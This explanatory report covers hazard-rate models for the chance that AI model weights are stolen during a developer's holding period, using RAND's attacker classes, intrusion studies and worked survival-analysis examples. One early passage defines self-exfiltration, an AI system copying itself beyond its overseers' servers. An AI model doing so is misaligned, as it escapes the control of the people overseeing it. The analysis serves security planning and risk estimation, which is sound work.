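# Hazard-Rate Models of AI Weight Theft Over a Holding Period

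## Weight theft during a hold and the meaning of a hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance of theft per month or per year. A hazard-rate model of weight theft uses it to calculate the chance that someone steals an AI model at some point while its developer is holding the model back. The mathematics is old and not specific to AI. Shaffer and Voicu (2026) point out in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* that engineers call the same rate the failure rate of a component, actuaries call it the force of mortality, and epidemiologists call it an incidence rate.

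### Why the first theft is the event that matters

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that represent what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why they are such a valuable target. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). To run a full stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

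A developer cannot reverse the theft of a model's weights. A developer that serves a model from its own systems can watch for misuse and ban customers, as CBS News describes Anthropic doing, but it loses that control once the model runs on someone else's hardware. In guidance summarised by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA say that holders of deliberately published weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere. A thief would have the same freedom. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a thief would also lack the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that give developers a reason to deploy their models safely. Recovering one copy would not help much if others remained in circulation. In 2024,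 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The event to model is therefore the first theft, meaning the first time a complete, usable copy of the weights leaves the developer's control without permission. A second theft can still do harm, particularly if the first thief is a state that keeps its copy to itself. But the developer has already lost exclusive control, and the first thief may pass the model on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes an adversary stripping out the safeguards and redistributing an unconstrained version at scale. Counting at most one theft also matches the standard set-up of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event.

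This definition excludes a rival that trains an imitation on a model's answers or learns the developer's training methods. It does cover self-exfiltration, which involves no human thief. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, uses the term for an AI system copying itself to storage outside the servers where its overseers meant it to stay. Such a copy counts as theft if it is complete and beyond the developer's control, even if nobody notices.

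### What a hold changes

A hold is a period in which a developer keeps a trained model's weights to itself, for example during a pause. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment, public deployment through an online interface, and installation on another organisation's premises. A hold removes the last two, but not necessarily the others. The developer may keep using the model every day for its own research, with staff and software accessing the weights, or it may put the weights in storage with no network connection.

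That choice substantially affects the chance of theft. RAND's analysis assumed that commercial models must be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. That limit doesn't apply to a model in storage and applies only partly to one in internal use. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much access is tolerable. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to around the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

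The hazard rate also has to cover every copy of the weights and every category of attack. RAND warns that an otherwise comprehensive defence fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, and that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A rate that covers only the main vault, or only hacking, is too low because theft from a forgotten backup or by a bribed employee would also end the hold.

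### RAND's classes of attack and protection

Any estimate of the hazard rate depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND sorts attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attack classes unchanged. The figures in the table are rough ceilings for a single operation.

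| Class | Typical operation | Team | Budget | Duration | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur or wholly untargeted attack | 1 person | $1,000 | Several days | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | 1 person | $10,000 | Several weeks | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Attack by a crime syndicate, or by an insider | 10 people | $1 million | Several months | SL3: can likely thwart them |
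| OC4 | Standard operation of a leading state agency | 100 people | $10 million | A year | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation of one of the most capable states | 1,000 people | $1 billion | Years | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

OC3 includes very different attackers. An insider has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but may already have access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. RAND's wording also weakens from "likely" to "plausibly" at the top of the scale. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for purpose-built facilities at that level, but a design is still some way from an operating facility.

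A security level does not by itself give a hazard rate, because RAND put no number on "likely" and no time limit on the protection. Dean adds both in his own version of the levels. The hazard rate also depends on how often attackers try. RAND's feasibility scores for individual attack methods refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely. It estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A hazard rate for one developer's weights would also require estimates of how many of those operations would target them and what attackers learn from one attempt to the next.

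### From a monthly chance to a chance over the hold

Suppose a developer can put a number on each month of the hold. Let q₁ be the chance of theft in the first month, q₂ the chance in the second month if the first passed without theft, and so on. The weights come through the hold only if they come through every month of it, so the survival probability after n months is a product:

survival probability = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

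The theft probability, meaning the chance of at least one theft by the end, is 1 minus that product.

The chance of theft can vary from month to month. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer moves the weights to a new data centre during a one-year hold, and that the chance of theft is 10% in the month of the move and 1% in each of the other eleven. The survival probability is 0.99¹¹ × 0.90, or 80.6%, so the theft probability is 19.4%. The yearly figure is the same whichever month the move happens in.

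The product is exact as long as each q is the chance for that month given everything that has happened before, even if the months are not independent. An analyst who uses one month's figure for all the others is assuming independence, or something like it.

A month is an arbitrary unit, and the continuous version does without it. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of theft per unit of time at moment t, given that no theft has happened yet. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of theft is h(t) × dt. Adding up the hazard rate from the start of the hold to time T gives the cumulative hazard, H(T), which is the area under the curve of h. The survival probability S(T) then follows in a few steps, which the statistics chapter *Survival Analysis* sets out as a proof:

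1. In each instant the survival probability falls by the hazard rate times whatever survival probability is left, so dS/dt = −h(t) × S(t).
2. Dividing both sides by S(t) gives the rate of change of ln S, which is therefore −h(t).
3. At the start S is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Adding up from 0 to T gives ln S(T) = −H(T).
4. Hence S(T) = exp(−H(T)), and the theft probability is 1 − exp(−H(T)).

The monthly and continuous versions agree. A month with a theft chance of q adds −ln(1 − q) to the cumulative hazard, and adding these terms over the hold gives the same overall survival chance as multiplying the monthly survival chances.

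Estimates usually arrive as a probability over some period, so the formula is often needed in reverse. If the theft probability over a period t is P, the constant hazard rate that would produce it is

rate = −ln(1 − P) / t

For example, a 10% chance of theft over a year corresponds to a rate of 0.105 per year, or 0.0088 per month. At that rate, the probability of theft over three years is 27.1%. The conversion finds the constant rate that fits P, but P alone is not enough to determine whether the hazard was constant during the period. Other families of curves, the best known of which is the Weibull, allow the hazard to rise or fall.

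If the chance of theft is 2% in every month, each month adds −ln(0.98), or about 0.0202, to the cumulative hazard. The 2% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real developer.

| Length of hold | Cumulative hazard | Survival probability | Theft probability | Plain addition of 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.242 | 78.5% | 21.5% | 24% |
| 36 months | 0.727 | 48.3% | 51.7% | 72% |
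| 60 months | 1.212 | 29.8% | 70.2% | 120% |

The cumulative hazard exceeds 1 before the end of the fifth year. This is possible because it is a running total of rates, not a probability. The probability of theft approaches 100% as the hold continues but never exceeds it.

### Adding probabilities, and losing the time unit

The last column of the table shows how multiplying the monthly chance of theft by the number of months overstates the risk. At 60 months the result is above 100%, which is impossible. At 36 months it is 20 percentage points too high, which is arguably more dangerous because the figure looks plausible.

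Adding the 2% monthly rates overstates the risk because each rate applies only if the weights have not already been stolen. The weights have a 49.3% chance of going 35 months without being stolen, so the chance, viewed from the start of the hold, that the first theft falls in month 36 is 2% of 49.3%, or just under 1%. Adding the chances calculated this way for all 36 months gives the correct total of 51.7%.

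Adding monthly probabilities is fairly accurate when the total is small. At 0.1% a month, addition gives 3.6% over three years, and the correct figure is 3.5%. The error grows quickly with larger probabilities, as Shaffer and Voicu show with an example from ordinary cybersecurity. A public scoring system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software flaw within 30 days. Scaling a score of 0.9 proportionally to 365 days gives a probability of nearly 1,100%, which is impossible. Converting the score to a hazard rate first gives about 0.077 per day and a yearly probability just under 1. Hazard rates can be added across time and the total converted back into a probability.

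A different error is to mistake the chance of theft in the next month for the chance over the whole hold. Whether a 2% risk of theft is tolerable depends on the period it covers. If it covers one month, the risk over a three-year hold is 51.7%. If it covers all three years, the monthly risk is about 0.06%. The two readings differ by a factor of 36 in the rate, far more than most disagreements about the quality of a developer's security. A manager who reads the figure correctly can still overlook the 51.7% risk when approving a hold one month at a time, because each renewal carries only a 2% risk.

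The hazard rate is defined given that no theft has happened yet, which also matters when estimating the risk partway through a hold. At 2% a month, the three-year hold begins with a 51.7% chance of theft. If the weights are still safe after two years, the chance of theft in the third year is 21.5%, the same as for the first year of any hold at that rate. The two safe years neither lower nor raise the later risk. The original 51.7% is the 38.4% chance of theft in the first two years, plus the 61.6% chance of reaching the third year safely multiplied by the 21.5% chance of theft in that year.

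The condition is that no theft has happened, which is stricter than no theft having been detected. RAND observes that most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions associated with state actors and other capable groups, go undiscovered for years. A developer that has detected no theft two years into a hold may therefore still not know whether the 21.5% applies to it, because the weights may already have been stolen.

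## Constant hazard and the test of intrusion records

The simplest hazard-rate model assumes a constant rate, such as a 2% risk of theft in every month of a hold. If the rate is λ, the cumulative hazard over a hold of length T is λT and the theft probability is 1 − exp(−λT). Statisticians call this the exponential model. Liu, Smola and colleagues (2016) point out in *Attributing Hacks*, a study of when attackers break into websites, that radioactive decay follows the same equation.

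### A hold that does not age

A radioactive atom does not wear out, and under a constant hazard neither does a hold. Suppose the weights have been safe for s years. The chance that they stay safe for a further t years is the probability of lasting s + t years divided by the probability of lasting s years:

exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs) = exp(−λt)

The s cancels, so the chance of a future theft does not depend on how long the weights have already been held without one. This property is called memorylessness, and only a constant hazard has it. At a rate of 0.10 per year, the chance of theft in the coming month is 0.83% both on the first day of a hold and after three years without a theft.

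The average time to the first theft is 1/λ, or ten years at this rate. The chance of theft passes 50% after 6.9 years and reaches 63.2% at ten years, so the average is not a period of safety, though a developer could easily misread it as one. The average is later than the 50% point because a minority of holds would last for decades.

Memorylessness is a strong assumption. It implies that the hazard rate is the same after three years as at the start, even though attackers have had time for reconnaissance, the developer has had time to improve security, and newer models may have made the weights less attractive to thieves. These changes could cancel out, but there is no general reason to expect that.

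A constant rate is easier to defend as an average. The theft probability depends only on the cumulative hazard, so a developer that knows the average rate over five years can treat it as constant and still get the right five-year probability. The result can be wrong when someone estimates the rate over one length of time and applies it to a hold of another length.

### Attempts per year times the chance of success

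The hazard rate depends on how often attackers try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose attackers make an average of r attempts a year, at times independent of one another, and each attempt succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. In a very short interval dt, the chance of an attempt is r × dt and the chance of a successful one is r × p × dt, so the hazard rate is r × p.

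Counting whole attempts gives the same result. If attackers make n attempts, the probability that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Under the assumptions above, the number of attempts in T years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of unrelated events, with an average of rT. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over that distribution gives exp(−rpT), the survival probability for a constant hazard of r × p.

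If attackers make an average of 5 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, the hazard rate is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 per year. The probability of theft is then 9.5% over one year and 39.3% over five. Both inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured either for a real developer. Fixing the number of attempts at exactly 5 a year changes the probabilities only slightly, to 9.6% and 39.7%.

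Mistakes in the inputs matter far more. If the true chance of success is 0.2% instead of 2%, the five-year theft probability falls to 4.9%, and if it is 20%, the probability rises to 99.3%. The result depends only on the product of r and p, so 50 attempts a year at 0.2% each carry the same risk as one attempt a year at 10%.

The formula makes precise RAND's remark that many attempts raise the total risk. But RAND's feasibility scores for single operations can't be used as values of p, because they run from 1 to 5 and loosely summarise expert opinion without assigning a probability to each score. RAND also asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with only the most widely available protections, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed further steps to obtain them. Both choices make success look more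 likely than a complete theft from a well-defended developer would be. However, RAND warns that its assessments may understate the threat, because capable attackers probably have methods that security experts don't know about.

Evidence on r is also thin. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That figure covers all targets, and one AI developer would normally account for only a small part of such a total. A state that wanted the weights badly could try much more often. RAND notes that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so an additional attack costs much less than the first.

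Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break both quantities down further. Their method estimates the harm that AI systems cause, and they have tested it mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They split the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor per year, because AI could affect the two differently, by drawing in new attackers or speeding up existing ones. They split the chance of success into the chances of completing each step of an attack. For weight theft, an analyst might suppose that an attacker has a 50% chance of entering the developer's network, a 40% chance of then reaching the systems that hold the weights, a 20% chance of gaining access to them, and a 50% chance of getting a full copy out. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 2% chance of success, provided that each figure is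 the chance of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded.

Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed breakdown into steps will miss some real paths to success that an expert asked about the overall outcome might have considered. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same step, so their combined estimates don't describe a coherent attack. The method therefore stops splitting a step when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

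Separating r from p also shows how to account for a new safeguard. For example, a safeguard that blocks half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would halve the hazard rate from 0.10 to 0.05 per year and lower the five-year theft probability from 39.3% to 22.1%. Halving the probability directly would give 19.7%, which is too low because the safeguard has to work against every attempt. In their model of software flaws, Shaffer and Voicu apply each safeguard once to the overall probability for simplicity, but they note that this can understate the remaining risk when attempts are relatively independent.

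### Adding attackers and routes

A developer faces more than one kind of attacker, and the weights stay secure only if all of them fail. When the sources of risk are independent, their survival probabilities multiply, so their hazards add: exp(−H₁) × exp(−H₂) = exp(−(H₁ + H₂)). Liu and colleagues use this to separate the causes of website break-ins, treating each site's total rate as the sum of contributions from its vulnerable features.

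The table divides the rate of 0.10 per year among three kinds of attacker. The division is hypothetical.

| Source | Hazard rate per year | Theft probability over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicates | 0.03 | 13.9% |
| Insiders | 0.02 | 9.5% |
| State agencies | 0.05 | 22.1% |
| All three | 0.10 | 39.3% |

Each of the first three rows shows the risk if that source were the only one. Adding their probabilities would give about 46%, which is too high because it counts a hold more than once if more than one source would have succeeded. Adding the rates avoids this error. The rates also show how much any single defence can achieve. Even if the developer stopped state agencies completely, the remaining rate of 0.05 per year would produce a 22.1% chance of theft over five years.

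An analyst can add theft rates across routes, as across attackers, provided that each route is a complete path to the weights. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, but many are only part of a path. Cracking a password, for example, may get an attacker into a network without getting the weights out. Giving each of the 38 vectors its own theft rate and adding the results would count the same operation several times. The analyst can avoid this by listing complete routes, such as an intrusion over the network or a bribed employee with access to a backup, and assigning each expected operation to one of them.

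Adding also gives the wrong total when sources share a weakness. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of fifteen flaws in the same web framework, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is about 26%. If attackers can exploit either all of them or none, the chance is about 2%, so assuming independence overstates the risk roughly thirteenfold. Similarly, three groups trying to steal weights through the same flaw in a developer's storage software are closer to one source of risk than to three, because all of them fail if the flaw turns out not to exist.

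### Several developers with comparable models

If three developers hold models of similar ability, a thief needs to steal from only one of them to get that capability. A government that wants to keep the capability out of other hands is therefore concerned with the first theft from any of the three. If each developer independently faces a theft rate of 0.10 per year, the combined rate is 0.30 per year, and the chance of at least one theft is 25.9% over one year and 77.7% over five. Each developer's own five-year risk is 39.3%.

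This calculation assumes that each additional developer attracts its own five attempts a year. Attackers might instead divide a fixed capacity among the targets. If three equally secure developers share five attempts a year, the combined rate stays at 0.10. The rate is higher when security is uneven and attackers know it. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success against each of two developers and a 6% chance against the third. If attackers direct all five attempts at the third, the combined rate is 0.30, the same as if three equally secure developers each faced five attempts.

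Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes a similar distinction in an economic model of competing AI labs, where the hazard is a catastrophe rather than a theft. In one version, the labs divide a fixed industry hazard, so adding labs does not by itself raise the total. In another, each lab adds its own fixed hazard. Labs may then respond to extra competitors by doing less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calibrated. Gan also finds that each lab bears only part of the hazard it creates. The same is true of security during a hold, because a developer that spends less on protection keeps all the savings, while a theft can undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

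### Experiments and records of intrusions

These calculations all assume a constant rate, but there is almost no data on weight theft to test that assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, so it evidently does not count as theft the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cites. Even if those leaks counted, two events would be too few to distinguish a constant hazard from a rising or falling one. The available tests use ordinary computer intrusions.

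The best-known evidence for a constant rate comes from a 1990s experiment described in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996). Jonsson and Olovsson invited undergraduate students to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did. From this and similar experiments, they proposed that an attacker passes through three phases. In the learning phase, success is rare and mostly a matter of luck. It becomes considerably more likely in the standard attack phase, when the attacker uses established methods, and less likely again in the innovative phase, when the attacker has to devise new ones.

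The times between breaches in the standard attack phase were consistent with an exponential distribution. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, concluded that the methods engineers use for component failures might therefore apply to security. That conclusion covers only the middle phase, and the three-phase account implies a hazard that rises and then falls over a whole campaign. A developer guarding a frontier model has presumably blocked most established attack methods, so its most serious attackers would spend much of their time in the innovative phase, where the experiment provides little support for a constant rate.

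Unless the sample is large, data can also fit an exponential curve well even when the hazard changes moderately over time. A Weibull curve has a shape number, k, that is 1 for a constant hazard, lower for a falling one and higher for a rising one. With an illustrative sample of 60 independent times, an estimate of k has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the sample could look exponential even if k were 0.8 or 1.2. The hazard after five years would be 28% lower than after one year if k were 0.8, and 38% higher if k were 1.2.

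*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) used far more data, covering intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computer systems. The exponential model fitted these data poorly. A Pareto distribution was a better fit for the time to a system's first intrusion, and a log-normal distribution was a better fit for the times between intrusions. The times between intrusions also became shorter as a system accumulated them, whereas under a constant rate the average gap would stay the same.

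The two curves imply different hazards:

- **Exponential:** the hazard stays the same.
- **Pareto:** the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, so a machine that has stayed clean for twice as long has half the hazard.
- **Log-normal:** the hazard starts near zero, climbs to a peak and then declines.

For a holding period, the result on first intrusions is more relevant because the model stops at the first theft. The choice of hazard curve can make a large difference. For example, a Pareto-type hazard proportional to 1/(t + 1), with t in years, can be scaled to give the same 9.5% theft probability in the first year as the constant hazard in the earlier example. The five-year probability is then 22.8%, compared with 39.3% for the constant hazard. The first-year probability alone therefore can't be used to choose between the two curves.

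Holm's results do not show that the hazard of weight theft falls over time. The Pareto fit describes a large population of machines, and it could arise even if each machine had its own constant rate, because the more exposed machines would tend to have their first intrusions early. The shortening gaps between intrusions are also weak evidence about a hold, because they occur only after a first intrusion.

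Another problem is that Holm studied malware on office machines, and much malware spreads to any vulnerable machine. A group that wants a particular model may prepare for months and must get a complete copy of the weights out. An infected office computer might be the first step in such an operation, but most infections do not bring an attacker close to a developer's weights. The time to infection therefore reflects how quickly common malware reaches ordinary computers more than how long a determined thief would need.

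The comparison is weaker still because a study of recorded intrusions includes only those that someone noticed. The security software on an office machine is much better at recognising common malware than an operation built to evade detection. RAND reports that, for many of the national security experts it interviewed, the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It concludes that analysing only detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. The missing cases could also change the apparent shape of the hazard if some kinds of intrusion take longer to discover than others.

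### Bursts of attacks

Attacks also tend to arrive in clusters, which is separate evidence against a constant rate. Some of the records showing this come from honeypots, decoy computers that researchers put online to record attacks. *Empirical analysis and statistical modeling of attack processes based on honeypots* (2007) compared several standard distributions with the times between attacks on such machines. A mixture of a Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted the data from every machine well, while the exponential alone was unsuitable. *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (2016) found that attack times failed the statistical tests for an exponential pattern even on the victim machines that came closest to one.

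The pattern extends beyond decoys. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) examined intrusions detected on five networks and found that a constant-rate Poisson process was very unlikely to have produced them. Some gaps between intrusions were much longer than an exponential distribution would predict. The test did not rule out a rate that stayed constant for a while and then jumped to a new level. Because the intrusions were dated by detection, the bursts may also partly reflect when defenders found them rather than when attackers carried them out.

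Reported data breaches show similar clustering. If the hazard were constant, the gaps between breaches would be exponentially distributed, with a standard deviation equal to their average. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) found that the standard deviation was larger than the average in every category of breach, and that gap lengths were correlated with one another. These breaches come from many organisations, so they are better evidence about the general level of attacks than about the risk to any one target.

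Liu and colleagues attribute sudden changes in the rate to the way attack methods spread among hackers. Skilled hackers often keep a new method to themselves while there are plenty of vulnerable sites, then sell or publish it when few are left. Less skilled attackers adopt it and produce a second wave of break-ins. The researchers' model therefore allows the hazard from each website feature to jump up or down at particular moments. On a large sample of hacked and apparently clean websites, it predicted break-ins better than a standard alternative in which each feature's effect stayed fixed. A version that allowed the hazard only to rise did slightly worse, which suggests that some waves died down.

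Most of these records cover attempts or ordinary intrusions, so they mainly help estimate r, the number of attempts, and only indirectly the hazard of weight theft. Clustering can change the theft probability even when the average number of attempts stays the same. The following table holds the average at 5 attempts a year and each attempt's chance of success at 2%. It assumes that bursts arrive at random and that attempts within a burst succeed or fail independently, which ignores anything attackers learn from one attempt to the next.

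| Pattern of attempts | Theft probability over one year | Theft probability over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts, 5 a year on average | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| Bursts of 5, one a year on average | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Bursts of 50, one every ten years on average | 6.2% | 27.2% |

Small bursts have little effect on the overall probability of theft, but large ones reduce it because many of the attempts come after an earlier attempt in the same burst has already succeeded, so they can't add to the chance of a first theft. A developer that multiplies the average number of attempts by the chance of success would therefore overstate the long-run risk in the third row.

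The same average would badly understate the risk during a burst of attempts. If 50 attempts come within one month, the chance of theft that month is 63.6%, but the constant-rate calculation, based on 5 attempts a year, gives 0.83%.

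## Rising hazard

Some changes can raise the hazard rate for months or years, and a constant rate fitted to the start of the hold then understates the later risk. An operation may need time to work through its steps, attackers may learn the developer's systems or improve their tools, or someone may find a new exploit (a working method of using a software flaw). A growing number of insiders or loosening discipline could also raise the rate. Bursts of attacks, by contrast, change when risk is concentrated within a hold but don't necessarily make the later years riskier than the early ones.

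### The Weibull and Gompertz curves

The Weibull curve makes the hazard rate proportional to a power of the time since the start:

h(t) = (k / a) × (t / a)^(k − 1)

H(T) = (T / a)^k

Here k is the shape parameter and a sets the time scale. The theft probability is 63.2% at T = a for every value of k. For any k above 1, the hazard starts at zero and rises over time. If k is 2, it rises linearly, so it is twice as high after two years as after one. If k is 1.5, it rises in proportion to the square root of time.

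The Gompertz curve takes its name from Benjamin Gompertz, a 19th-century actuary who studied human death rates. The hazard starts at some level h₀ and grows by the same percentage in every year:

h(t) = h₀ × exp(g × t)

H(T) = (h₀ / g) × (exp(g × T) − 1)

The growth rate g equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so a hazard that doubles every year has a g of 0.693 per year.

The table gives every curve the same 9.5% theft probability in the first year.

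| Hazard | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.5% | 25.9% | 39.3% |
| Weibull, k = 1.5 | 9.5% | 40.5% | 67.3% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 9.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% |
| Gompertz, doubling every year | 9.5% | 50.3% | 95.5% |

The Weibull hazard with k = 2 produces more risk than the Gompertz hazard over three years but less over five. The Weibull hazard doubles between the first year and the second and doubles again by the fourth, whereas the Gompertz hazard doubles every year.

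The curves also suit different causes. A Weibull hazard with k above 1 suits a process that starts from nothing, such as a new operation against a new target. A Gompertz hazard suits a trend already under way when the hold begins, such as progress in attack tools. The hazard from such a trend depends on the date, so if it doubles every year, a hold that starts two years later starts with four times the hazard. Rebuilding the storage system might force an attacker to start again, but it wouldn't undo progress in attack tools.

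### Operations with several steps

Suppose an attacker must enter the developer's network, then reach the systems that hold the weights, then get a full copy out. Each step takes four months on average, and within a step the chance of finishing is the same every day. The operation takes 12 months on average, but it is unlikely to succeed in the first few weeks because all three steps would have to go unusually fast.

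The theft probability is the chance that a Poisson count with an average of x reaches at least three, where x is T/4 and T is in months:

theft probability = 1 − exp(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

The table compares this with a constant hazard and with an operation of six shorter steps. All three have an average time to theft of 12 months.

| Time since the start | Constant hazard | Three steps of 4 months | Six steps of 2 months |
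|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22.1% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 39.3% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| 12 months | 63.2% | 57.7% | 55.4% |
| 24 months | 86.5% | 93.8% | 98.0% |

In the three-step case, the hazard rate is only about 0.006 per month after one month. It passes the constant model's 0.083 after about six and a half months, then levels off towards 0.25 because an attacker who has been working for a long time probably has only one step left. A Weibull curve with k = 3 has a similar early shape but keeps climbing.

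A first quarter without a theft is therefore weak evidence that the weights will stay safe for the rest of the holding period. If they are still safe after three months, the chance of theft in the next three is 15.7%, almost four times the chance in the first three. The chance over the next twelve months is 71.1%, compared with 57.7% for the first twelve. A first quarter without a theft is also weak evidence that nobody is attacking, since it would happen 96% of the time even with this operation under way.

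The example assumes that the attacker begins on the first day of the hold, which could easily be wrong. A state agency may have been inside the network since before the model finished training. If it has already completed two of the three steps, the hazard is a constant 0.25 per month and the theft probability reaches 52.8% by month 3. The total hazard can also be flat if attackers start new operations at a steady rate, because at any moment some operations are beginning while others are close to finishing.

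Defenders can also interrupt the sequence. Suppose that at each step after the attacker enters the network, the defenders are as likely to evict the attacker as the attacker is to complete the step, and an evicted attacker must start again. Each entry then has a one-in-four chance of ending in theft, and the average time to theft rises from 12 months to 28. The hazard levels off at about 0.04 per month instead of 0.25.

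### The Idaho time-to-compromise model

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried to put times on the individual steps. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimated how long an attacker needs to take over one visible component of a computer system. They divided the work into three subprocesses:

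- **Using a ready exploit.** The component has a known flaw and the attacker already has an exploit for it. This takes one working day on average. The probability that the attacker is in this position is P₁ = 1 − exp(−v × m / 9,447), where v is the number of known flaws on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and 9,447 is the number of known flaws in the public database the researchers used. They set m at 50 for a novice and 450 for an expert.
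- **Finding or writing an exploit for a known flaw.** The attacker tries the known flaws one by one, at an average of 5.8 days each. An expert needs only one try on average because the model assumes that experts can exploit every flaw.
- **Waiting for or discovering a new flaw.** New flaws appear at a constant rate, on average one every 30.42 days. An expert can use all of them and a novice only 15%, so this subprocess takes an expert 21.0 days on average and a novice 193.4.

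The overall average is a weighted sum of the three times:

average time = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃(1 − P₁)u

In this formula, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times of the subprocesses in the order listed, and u is the chance that none of the known flaws is usable.

The time needed to find or write an exploit is distributed like the total time for two successive steps averaging 2.9 days each, so the hazard rises within that subprocess. But over a long hold, the build-up of unpatched flaws matters more. By the formula, an expert needs an average of 21.0 days with no known flaws, 5.6 days with one, and 2.9 days with nineteen. McQueen and colleagues concluded that the time to compromise a component falls unless the defenders constantly install patches or disable vulnerable services. This could be a problem for a developer that seals a system at the start of a hold and then neglects it.

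Their case study also shows that a partial clean-up may achieve little. Security work on an industrial control system removed 86% of its known flaws, but the weakest component still had 11 of its original 19. An expert's average time to compromise that component rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 days.

McQueen and colleagues had not validated these estimates and described their choice of one working day as somewhat arbitrary. The figures also measure an attacker's working time on one component, whereas a theft may require compromising several components and waiting for long periods. More fundamentally, the model covers only components an attacker can see. A developer that stores the weights offline might be able to leave some flaws unpatched without increasing the hazard much, as long as no insider or infected device gives an attacker a way into the offline system.

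### Familiarity and the honeymoon effect

Attackers may also need time to understand a system before they can find its flaws. Clark, Frei and colleagues (*Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, 2010) looked for this effect in 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs. For each release, they compared the time until the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time between the first flaw and the second. They called the initial period a honeymoon and counted it as positive if it was longer than the second period.

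Of the 700 releases, 431 (62%) had a positive honeymoon. Conventional software engineering would predict the reverse, because users usually find and report the easiest bugs soon after a release. The median honeymoon lasted 110 days, and the median ratio between the two intervals was 1.54. For major releases the ratio was 1.8.

If flaws were discovered at a constant rate, the first interval would be the longer one about half the time, and the median ratio would be about 1. The 62% figure is clearly above half, but the pattern is far from universal. The share was 49% for releases from 2004, and individual honeymoons ranged from one day to more than three years. The 700 releases are also not independent, because versions of the same package share code and often share flaws.

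The results for old code support familiarity as the explanation. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unnoticed for at least one release. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code. Clark and colleagues suggest that finding one flaw may teach attackers about similar ones, produce tools they can reuse, or draw other attackers to the same software. They did not test which explanation was correct.

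A developer's newly built storage system could therefore have a hazard that rises over its first months as attackers learn about it. If the system runs on software attackers already know, the hazard may not start low. When Clark and colleagues included releases that were already vulnerable to a previously disclosed flaw, the median honeymoon fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0.

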